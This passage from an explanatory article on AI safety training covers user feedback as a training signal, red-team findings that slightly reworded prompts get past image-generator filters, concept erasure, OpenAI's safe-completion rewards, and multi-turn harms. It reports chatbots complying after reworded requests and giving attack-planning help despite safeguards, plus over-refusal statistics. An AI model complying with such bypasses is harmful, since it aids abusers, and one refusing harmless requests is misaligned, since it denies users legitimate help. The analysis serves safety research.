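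Praise was rarer and could be misleading. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised replies followed jailbreak attempts, with users encouraging the model to continue. Training on this praise would reward the model for complying with such requests.

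Refusals do not seem to have caused many complaints. Less than 3% of replies were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users responded with negative feedback, praise or no feedback. Most complaints were about replies that weren't good enough.

The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve a model. Besides promoting praised replies and suppressing criticised ones, they had GPT‑4o‑mini use each complaint to write a better answer to the original request, then fine-tuned a smaller model on the new answers. For comparison, they also had GPT‑4o‑mini write answers without the feedback.

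The table shows the results for Vicuna‑7B, a small open model, with data from WildChat. MT‑Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT‑4 scored the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

| Training data for Vicuna‑7B | MT‑Bench | WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised replies promoted, criticised ones suppressed | 6.15 | 24.3 |
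| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same kind of requests, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions but the worst on the hard ones. On WildBench, ignoring the feedback and training on a stronger model's answers to random requests worked better. A second small model, Mistral‑7B, also did worse on WildBench when the researchers used complaints to generate the new answers. These tests measure general quality, so they do not show whether any of the methods made a model safer.

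### Do the automated judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was useful and that the automated judges did not detect its usefulness.

To test this, they took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model insert four kinds of error, such as swapping a cause and its effect or deleting an essential detail. This produced 2,000 answers with known mistakes. Another model then tried to improve each one, once with a simulated complaint explaining what to fix and once without. They also ran the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

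| Model revising the answer | Data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3‑8B | Inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3‑8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test, even a message that something was wrong, with no further detail, raised the share of errors fixed by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

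The researchers next had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of the two revised answers without being told about the complaint. On the real data, it tended to prefer the answers written without feedback. In cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, it picked that answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections to the content.

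A judge may miss an error for the same reason that a model fails to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the inserted error by itself, compared with 72.2% where it had needed feedback. A user who knows what is wrong can therefore supply information that neither the model nor its judge has.

The evidence is strong for the inserted errors, because the researchers knew what the mistakes were, but weaker for the real complaints. A real complaint counted as "fixed" if the new answer did what the user had asked for, which clearly favors the model that had been given the request. A person who checked a sample of these verdicts agreed with them only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for the inserted errors.

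The two papers give different reasons why answers written with feedback often lose these comparisons. In the 2025 experiments, a reward model also tended to prefer answers written without feedback, and the researchers concluded that feedback does not reliably help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a good case that the judges' bias explains part of this result. GPT‑4 also scored the trained models in the 2025 experiments, so the same bias may have lowered some of those scores. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that training on complaints works better than the earlier results suggest.

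They also left praise out of their data, so their findings don't contradict the evidence that users praise successful jailbreaks. Training on complaints can be just as harmful. A user who complains that a threatening message is too mild tells the chatbot how to improve it, and a revision that follows the advice would count as a success in the test on real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered those complaints, keeping the 48% that seemed to apply to anyone asking the same question, but this doesn't check whether the user should get what they want. A developer who trains on complaints would still have to check each one against its own policy first.

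## Image generators and harmless-looking prompts

In June 2026 the BBC reported that small changes to a popular, innocent-looking prompt for making odd pictures in ChatGPT could produce sexualised and violent ones. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, had found the problem in early May. It wrote in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that changing a word or two was enough. The researchers never asked for the subjects that appeared, which included torture and sexual abuse.

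OpenAI replied that it had investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that the researchers said small changes could still get round these safeguards. In mid-July Mindgard wrote that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour after minor changes to the prompt. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from alarming results, but OpenAI treated the problem as real in its reply.

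### What OpenAI may have changed

In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether it had retrained the image generator or only a filter. Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier, because slight variations of the prompt still worked. That is weak evidence, since a retrained generator can also fail on variations. The statement's wording is a better clue, because a safeguard against a type of prompt sounds like a filter. OpenAI also already had several filters that it could update.

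OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published about two weeks before Mindgard's audit, describes these filters. Classifiers check each request before the generator produces an image. A separate model, which can reason about OpenAI's written policy, then checks the text and any pictures the user supplied. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI says it has improved these filters with new training based on feedback it has collected, so the retraining loop does include them.

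The company tested the filters with prompts designed to produce images that violate its policy. The generator creates the image immediately in standard mode, while in thinking mode a model first reasons about the request and can search the web.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Share of these caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
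| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In thinking mode, 6.7% of images violated the policy, compared with 22.0% in the other mode, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The remaining violating images were harder to detect, and the prompt check caught fewer than half of them. Perhaps the model had already made safe pictures from the requests whose wording was openly harmful. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so in both modes just under 0.9% of all images violated the policy and escaped both checks.

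The prompt check loses most of its benefit when a prompt looks harmless. If it caught nothing and the image check did as well as before, the share of violating images missed in standard mode would rise from 3.9% to 12.7%. The prompt check was also slightly less effective on violating images that the image check missed, which is where OpenAI needed it most. It caught 69% of those, compared with 78% of the ones that the image check also caught.

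Even a low failure rate lets through many harmful images when usage is high. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million violated the policy (an invented rate) and 12.7% of those got through, about 500 would reach users every week.

### Why searching the prompts fails

A developer can find threatening messages by searching its logs, because the harm is in the text. With an image generator, the harm may be only in the picture, and the prompt that produced it can look like thousands of others that produced nothing objectionable. Searching the prompts won't find these pictures, so the developer also has to store the images and rely on a classifier to detect the harmful ones. That classifier can have the same kind of blind spot as OpenAI's text classifier.

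Finding one bad picture doesn't solve the problem either. The developer can search for similar prompts, but an image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. Suppose a prompt leads to a gory picture once in 100 attempts. If the developer labels the prompt as harmful and trains a filter to block it, the filter will prevent 99 harmless pictures for every gory one. A filter that checks the picture instead can block just the gory one.

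User feedback may work better here than it does for threatening messages, because someone who asks for a picture of a picnic and gets a corpse has good reason to complain. But the people who shared the prompt that Mindgard studied wanted strange pictures, and some may have been pleased with a disturbing one.

### A contest to find innocent-looking prompts

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) collected failures of this kind through a public contest that ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, and four versions of the open model Stable Diffusion. If a picture was harmful, they could submit it with the prompt and explain what was wrong. Five professional raters then judged each submission, and the participant earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the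 image unsafe.

Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. One person supplied more than a third of these, so for some analyses the researchers used only a random sample of that person's pairs to keep them from dominating the results.

Quaye and colleagues ran automatic filters on all the pairs, using five classifiers for the text and seven for the images. They counted a prompt or image as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe. By that standard, about 1,070 of the images were unsafe, and their prompts divide as follows. (The numbers of images are calculated from the paper's percentages.)

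| How the filters and raters judged the prompt | Unsafe images | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filters flagged it | 215 | 20% |
| Filters passed it, raters judged it unsafe | 437 | 41% |
| Filters passed it, raters judged it safe | 421 | 39% |

A developer that used these filters to search its prompts would therefore have missed 80% of the unsafe images. A better text filter might have found up to half of the missed ones, since raters could see something wrong with their prompts. The remaining 39% of unsafe images came from prompts that the filters didn't flag and most raters considered harmless. The true share may be higher, because raters judged the prompt and image in the same task, and a gory picture can make an innocent prompt look suspicious.

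The image filters did much better but still passed 14% of the unsafe images. The paper's lower figure, 9.9%, is the number of misses as a share of all submissions, including those with safe images. The filters also flagged about 13% of the images that raters considered safe, so they were not especially lenient.

These rates would not apply to ordinary traffic, because the contest rewarded prompts that looked harmless. The generators and filters are also three years old. But ordinary users could easily trigger some of these failures by accident, since participants reported using no particular trick in half of the submissions.

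### What the failures had in common

Many of the prompts described something harmless that looks like something harmful, and the generators drew the harmful version. Others used words with a second meaning in a particular culture, or combined things that are harmless on their own. The generators also handled negation badly, sometimes drawing what the prompt had ruled out.

Many triggers were everyday words. The ones most closely associated with sexual images were mostly digital art terms, and the names of certain nationalities tended to produce stereotypes. A developer could not block such words without refusing an enormous number of harmless requests. The problem in these cases is what the generator has learned to associate with the words.

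People also disagreed about some of the harms. Participants reported sexual content in 821 submissions, and at least three raters reported it in 769. The corresponding figures were 322 and 214 for violence, and 407 and 3 for stereotypes and bias.

Quaye and colleagues suggest that what people consider a stereotype depends heavily on their background, and they acknowledge that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. If the participants were right, a developer that accepted only majority labels would keep fewer than 1% of the examples of stereotyping. That is a *q* below 0.01 in the formula from the first section, which would make these images nearly as hard to learn from as images nobody had noticed.

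### Erasing a concept from the generator

Once a developer knows which concept the generator wrongly draws, it can try to remove that concept from the generator itself. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this using only a short description of the concept, such as "nudity".

Their method applies to diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At each step, the model predicts which part of the image is noise. It can do this with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes. In normal use, the model exaggerates this difference so that the picture fits the prompt more closely. Concept erasure trains the model to reverse the difference for the concept being erased, so that the picture fits that concept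 less.

The researchers make two copies of the model. They freeze one and train the other to match this target whenever the prompt names the concept:

target = *u* − η(*k* − *u*)

Here *u* is the frozen model's prediction without a prompt, and *k* is its prediction when given the name of the concept. The term in brackets is the direction in which the name shifts the prediction. The minus sign reverses that direction, and η sets the size of the shift.

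Each prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose that for one of them *u* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5. With η at 0, the target is 0.2, so naming the concept would have no effect. With η at 1, the target is −0.1, which is as far below the unprompted prediction as *k* is above it. The trained copy therefore learns to avoid the concept when someone asks for it, rather than just ignore the request.

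The researchers designed the formula to divide the probability of each image by the original model's estimate, raised to the power η, of how likely that image is to show the concept. With η at 1, an image with a 90% chance of showing nudity becomes 90 times less likely relative to one with a 1% chance. Bayes' rule turns this division into a difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions.

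The copy being trained produces partly finished images of the concept, and the frozen copy makes both predictions for them, so no one has to collect training pictures. The training took 1,000 small updates.

The alternative is to remove the offending pictures from the original training data and retrain from scratch, which is expensive. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0 and used 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues then gave that version 4,703 prompts from a test of inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the results, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Erasure removed sexual content about as well as this retraining did.

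### When the prompt never names the concept

How well retraining prevents harmful images from harmless-looking prompts depends heavily on which of the model's weights it changes. Cross-attention weights connect the picture to the words of the prompt. Changing only these weights removes a concept when the prompt names it, which is enough to block requests for a particular artist's style but would do little to prevent a nude from appearing when someone asks for a beach.

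Other weights help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. The researchers changed these to erase nudity, since they wanted it gone from every picture. But this can erase other things too. When they erased Van Gogh's style this way, the model also lost aspects of other artists' styles.

The method also requires the developer to name the concept to erase. "Nudity" is fairly clear, but the pictures Mindgard obtained showed too many kinds of cruelty for one short phrase to cover. Erasing something broader, like blood, might ruin medical illustrations and pictures of historical battles. The frozen model must also have learned to associate the description with the concept, because the training target depends on how the description changes the model's predictions.

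The method might not work in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator added to ChatGPT that year as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes text. This generator does not predict noise, so a developer would need a different target.

*Obliviate* (2026) adapts erasure to generators of this kind, again using a frozen model and a setting for how strongly to push away from the concept. The best setting depended on the model. On Liquid, a moderate push removed much of the unwanted content with little effect on image quality. On EMU3‑GEN, a stronger push removed more but made the images noticeably worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting that worked on one generator will preserve image quality on another.

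### Concepts that come back

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes concept erasure as fragile, because an erased concept can return when someone fine-tunes the model again. Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote in 2023 that no one could circumvent their erasure method, even with access to the model's weights. Researchers had mostly tested how thoroughly a method removed a concept and how well it preserved everything else, and had paid little attention to whether the concept stayed erased.

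One likely reason is that the model can meet the training target by avoiding the concept, without losing what it has learned about it. Later training on unrelated pictures can weaken that avoidance while leaving the learned information in place.

This is an obvious problem for models that anyone can download and fine-tune, but it also matters to companies that keep their models private. Every round of retraining on new logs is further fine-tuning, so a developer who removed a model's ability to generate nudity could partly restore it a few months later while training the model to draw better hands.

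Regression tests can reveal this, but one picture per prompt is not enough. If a prompt produces a harmful image 1% of the time, the developer has to generate about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Safer pictures or more blocking

OpenAI's newer results show how much a released product can depend on blocking. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two versions of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. The table shows the results for one of those versions, Sunburst.

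| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---:|---:|
| **All prompts** | | |
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% |
| **Sexual prompts** | | |
| Safe image | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 2.07% | 0.52% |

Prompts on most subjects usually produced a safe picture, but sexual prompts usually produced none, and their share of safe images was the same for both generators. This fits Mindgard's view that filters were holding back a tendency that OpenAI had not removed, but does not prove it. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked even if a filter stopped it before the generator drew anything, so these figures don't show what the generator would have drawn.

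The percentages imply that the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% is based on only 193 sexual prompts, for which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe images and Sunburst showed one. OpenAI found no statistically significant change in the share of unsafe images shown, either overall or for any subject.

Image generators that rely on blocking harmful requests tend to produce worse images when the blocking fails. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tended to answer a harmful request with a milder image. Seedream tended either to block the request or, when its filters failed, to produce a highly toxic or disturbing image. On one safety test, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40% of Seedream's were safe. Both models did badly with violence, so softening requests was far from a complete solution.

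### Grok and pictures of real people

In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a public outcry by producing sexualised images of real people when users asked for them. Users often stated openly what they wanted, so the failure was much easier to foresee than the one Mindgard found. A commentary from the University of Oxford argued that it was not a sudden glitch, because xAI had designed Grok with fewer safeguards than other chatbots and earlier warnings had gone unheeded, even after its video generator made sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

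Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the prompt Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Mindgard supplied a video of it working that weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt itself. Mindgard said the prompt sometimes needs several attempts, which is a plausible explanation.

Grok's images were more stylised than ChatGPT's, which looked more like photographs. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought the difference might come from each company's training data. If so, a company can use a prompt from another company's logs to detect a problem in its own model, but it will have to look at its own model's images to find out what the problem is.

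In October the Guardian tested chatbots with an AI-generated picture of a woman wearing a hijab. Grok and ChatGPT removed the hijab when asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Google's Gemini at first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings from photos of real people without their consent, but it produced a picture without the hijab after the Guardian reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude, which cannot edit images, said it would not make such a change. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) adds that the chatbots refused some requests to remove a dress.

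Even an image filter that worked perfectly on nudity would have trouble with the hijab case, because the finished picture shows a woman with her hair uncovered, which is harmless in almost any other context. The harm comes from altering a picture of someone who chose to cover her hair, so a filter has to compare the original with either the result or the request. OpenAI's checks for Images 2.5 include one that analyzes the user's picture and prompt together for signs of a malicious edit.

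The developer also has to decide whether such an edit is inappropriate. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment to the Guardian. If a company's policy bans undressing someone but not removing a hijab, its reviewers will label the edit as safe, and retraining will teach the filter to allow similar edits.

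## ChatGPT and harm that no single message shows

The same text can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks for it and why. Someone who wants to know how car thieves work may be writing a crime novel or planning a theft. OpenAI used to train its models to guess the purpose from the request, then help fully if that purpose seemed innocent and refuse otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, all at OpenAI, 2025) describes the method that replaced this. OpenAI used the new method to train GPT‑5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025.

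### From judging the request to judging the reply

Refusing requests based on their apparent intent works when people make a harmful purpose obvious, but it works poorly for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with this older approach, treated one as an engineering calculation and answered in full, but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

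On subjects such as virology, this forced OpenAI's policy writers to either have the model refuse almost everything or accept that it would sometimes give dangerous detail in response to an innocent-sounding question.

OpenAI therefore changed the policy along with the training. The rule on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions, and now depends on whether the reply would make it materially easier to do harm. For example, ChatGPT may give a broad overview of how car thieves usually operate, but not a usable plan. If the user says outright that they intend to hurt someone, it should refuse to give even the overview.

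The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model each prompt with the written policy for that subject. The model responds with a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI discards examples that another model flags as unsafe. It then fine-tunes on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

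The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward for each reply:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* is a safety score between 0 and 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, *h*, is also between 0 and 1. A reply can get a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by helping indirectly, for example with a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal.

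The table shows how this might work for a dual-use question. The scores are invented.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation plus one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, whereas enough helpfulness could in a weighted sum like the one in the earlier example of users' approval. But the last row shows that helpfulness can still make up for a small violation, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy.

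The reward also depends on an accurate safety score, so a veiled threat that the scoring model misses can still earn a high reward.

### How much safer GPT‑5 was

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic. More than half concerned wrongdoing, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private information. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the replies. GPT‑5 in its thinking mode gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

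The new training probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer, but it made little difference on malicious prompts overall and did slightly worse on those about wrongdoing. Much of GPT‑5's 10-point gain on malicious prompts may therefore have come from something else, although Yuan and colleagues think stronger models also learn the method better.

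The smaller model's safe replies to malicious prompts became more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative 3, so the model could gain a point or two without giving malicious users any of what they wanted.

GPT‑5's failures also tended to be milder than o3's. OpenAI tested both production models on 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. Of the unsafe replies, 14.7% of GPT‑5's had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

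Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grader. Three to five of them compared GPT‑5's and o3's replies to each of 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They rated 90% of GPT‑5's replies and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT‑5 more helpful in 56% of the comparisons and o3 in 32%.

Averages like these can hide inconsistency. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts for the same task with different apparent intent. Some models looked safe overall yet changed their behaviour after a minor rewording, the weakness that safe-completions were meant to fix. Others gave general but still unsafe answers.

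### A harmless reply in a harmful conversation

Judging the reply doesn't help if the reply is harmless by itself. Suppose a user asks for a short, friendly text that says "Hope you got home safely", which almost anyone might send. If the same user told the chatbot an hour earlier that a former partner had blocked their number and moved away to avoid them, the text is a threat.

A reviewer who sees only the last request and its reply will label them harmless. Retraining on that label makes the chatbot more likely to give the same reply to the next person who makes that request, whatever they said earlier. If another reviewer reads the whole conversation and labels the same reply as harassment, a classifier that reads only single messages can't learn from both labels, because its input is identical in both cases.

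Some invented numbers show how much the earlier messages can help. Suppose one in 1,000 people who request such a text is harassing someone. A filter that checks only the request would have to block 999 harmless texts to stop that one. Suppose also that half of the harassers and one in 1,000 of the other users have mentioned being blocked. About one in three users who mentioned it is then a harasser. A filter that checks the whole conversation can therefore be far more selective, but it will still miss the half of harassers who never mentioned being blocked.

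People who want harmful help can also get it gradually. In *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman tested four popular chatbots in sustained conversations for harms named in Canada's online safety law. In roughly one in three attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. The chatbots differed widely. When all four were given the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, while Claude refused every version.

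The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency's prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals, on all four, but that each still went on to give usable help with planning an attack.

### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

Harm can also build up in a conversation with someone who has no wish to hurt anyone else. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its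 rules.

Long conversations would be riskier even without this decline, because the model has more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

OpenAI also described a problem that is easier to miss. Someone who has not slept for two nights might enthusiastically tell ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the belief. The user sounds happy and asks for nothing forbidden.

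On October 3, OpenAI deployed a model retrained to deal with such conversations, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The work covered suicide and self-harm, severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to what good and bad replies look like. It used these guides to train the model and track its performance. Some of the signs are indirect, since someone thinking about suicide may not say so. For emotional reliance, the guide distinguishes ordinary use from an attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, obligations or well-being.

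More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies for the model to learn from, rating replies from different models or advising on the approach. In OpenAI's example of a reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT acknowledges the person's fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this and suggests ways to calm down and find help. Meta, by contrast, taught BlenderBot to change the subject with a canned reply.

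OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. The table gives the results, along with how often each kind of conversation occurs.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
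| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT‑4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in automated tests, August version of GPT‑5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies in automated tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

These shares are small, but 0.15% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve, because small measurement differences matter a lot when the signs are so rare.

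The falls in undesired replies in production traffic are the most relevant figures and also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI can only measure replies in conversations it detects, so a fall of 65% excludes conversations where the signs were too subtle to detect. It also did not publish how common undesired replies were before the update. The result for suicide and self-harm reflects other new safeguards as well as the retrained model.

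OpenAI's changes around that time included moving sensitive conversations to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system routes each message separately and may switch models in the middle of a chat. This can protect people before the next round of retraining, but only if the system detects that the conversation has become sensitive.

### What the clinicians found

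The improvement was smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the other measurements. The clinicians judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT‑4o. In the automated tests, the rate of undesired replies about psychosis and similar conditions fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

The automated tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT‑5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT‑4o. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT‑5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT‑4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure also held for the clinicians' test, their 39% reduction would imply an improvement of at most 19% between August and October. This is a rough calculation, because the figures come from different sets of conversations.

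This may be because the model learned to meet the standards in OpenAI's guides better than those of clinicians. The guides shaped both the training and the measurements, much as one classifier both supplied BlenderBot's safety examples and scored the results.

The clinicians' agreement with each other, the 71–77% mentioned in the first section, is also weaker than it sounds. If half of the replies they judged were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71–77% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 92% in an automated test therefore doesn't mean that any given clinician would be satisfied with 92% of the replies.

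Some replies may be plainly wrong, but others may be a matter of professional judgement, such as how soon to mention a hotline to someone who mainly wants to talk. If a developer settles such cases by majority vote, the model may learn to treat a contested choice as the right one.

OpenAI also built a test from long conversations based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test, but did not specify in the announcement whether that figure counts individual replies or whole conversations. If each reply were 95% reliable and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of mistakes.

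### Carrying warnings into the next conversation

A person may reveal a harmful intention in one chat and ask for help in another, so the model responds to a conversation that doesn't include the warning.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety work. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only if they are relevant to a serious concern. Mental health experts advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier warnings in the same conversation.

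In tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm someone else. In tests across several conversations, GPT‑5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the scores themselves, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

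The notes are not always accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could do more damage than a mistake in one reply, because it might lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request in a later chat as suspicious. OpenAI found that adding the notes made no meaningful difference to which replies people preferred in everyday conversations. That is reassuring about most users, but such a test would include very few people whose notes wrongly contain a warning about them.

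OpenAI has since begun testing new models for this kind of risk. The GPT‑6 Astra system card describes difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention. OpenAI tested the model both alone and with "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. The company reports significant gains on every set. The conversations imitate risky situations, so the results don't measure how many real ones ChatGPT misses.

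In May, OpenAI said it might extend its work on context to subjects such as cybersecurity. By the time it released Astra, it had also made its cybersecurity safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. This partly brings back the old practice of judging intent, but with better evidence than the wording of one request, because a user's record can show a pattern that no single reply would reveal.

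Someone can still avoid leaving such a pattern, for example by spreading requests over several accounts or different companies' chatbots. A novelist, nurse or security researcher could also be wrongly suspected, because they may ask about dangerous subjects for months and each question could make the next look more suspicious.

### When caution goes too far

The obvious drawback of stricter training is refusals, but a chatbot can also fail people by sympathising with them without answering. *EmoRSS* (2026) examined 128 harmless requests that expressed strong emotion. Llama‑3.1‑8B gave a useful answer to 98 of them and Qwen3‑8B to 110. Adjusting the models raised these numbers to 112 and 119. Searching replies for phrases like "I can't" would miss some of the failures, because a reply can acknowledge the user's feelings and ignore the question without refusing anything.

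Training a model to recognise distress carries a particular risk that it will mistake ordinary conversations for a crisis. A student who writes "I'm going to die if I fail this exam, please explain integration" needs help with integration. OpenAI's announcement of the October retraining gave no figure for how often the new model made this mistake.

Stricter models are not always safer, either. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, most of them now several generations old. They measured how often each refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful replies to toxic ones. The table shows the results for five of the models on one of the four test sets.

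| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests that got a harmful reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falcon‑3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen‑2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama‑3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek‑R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

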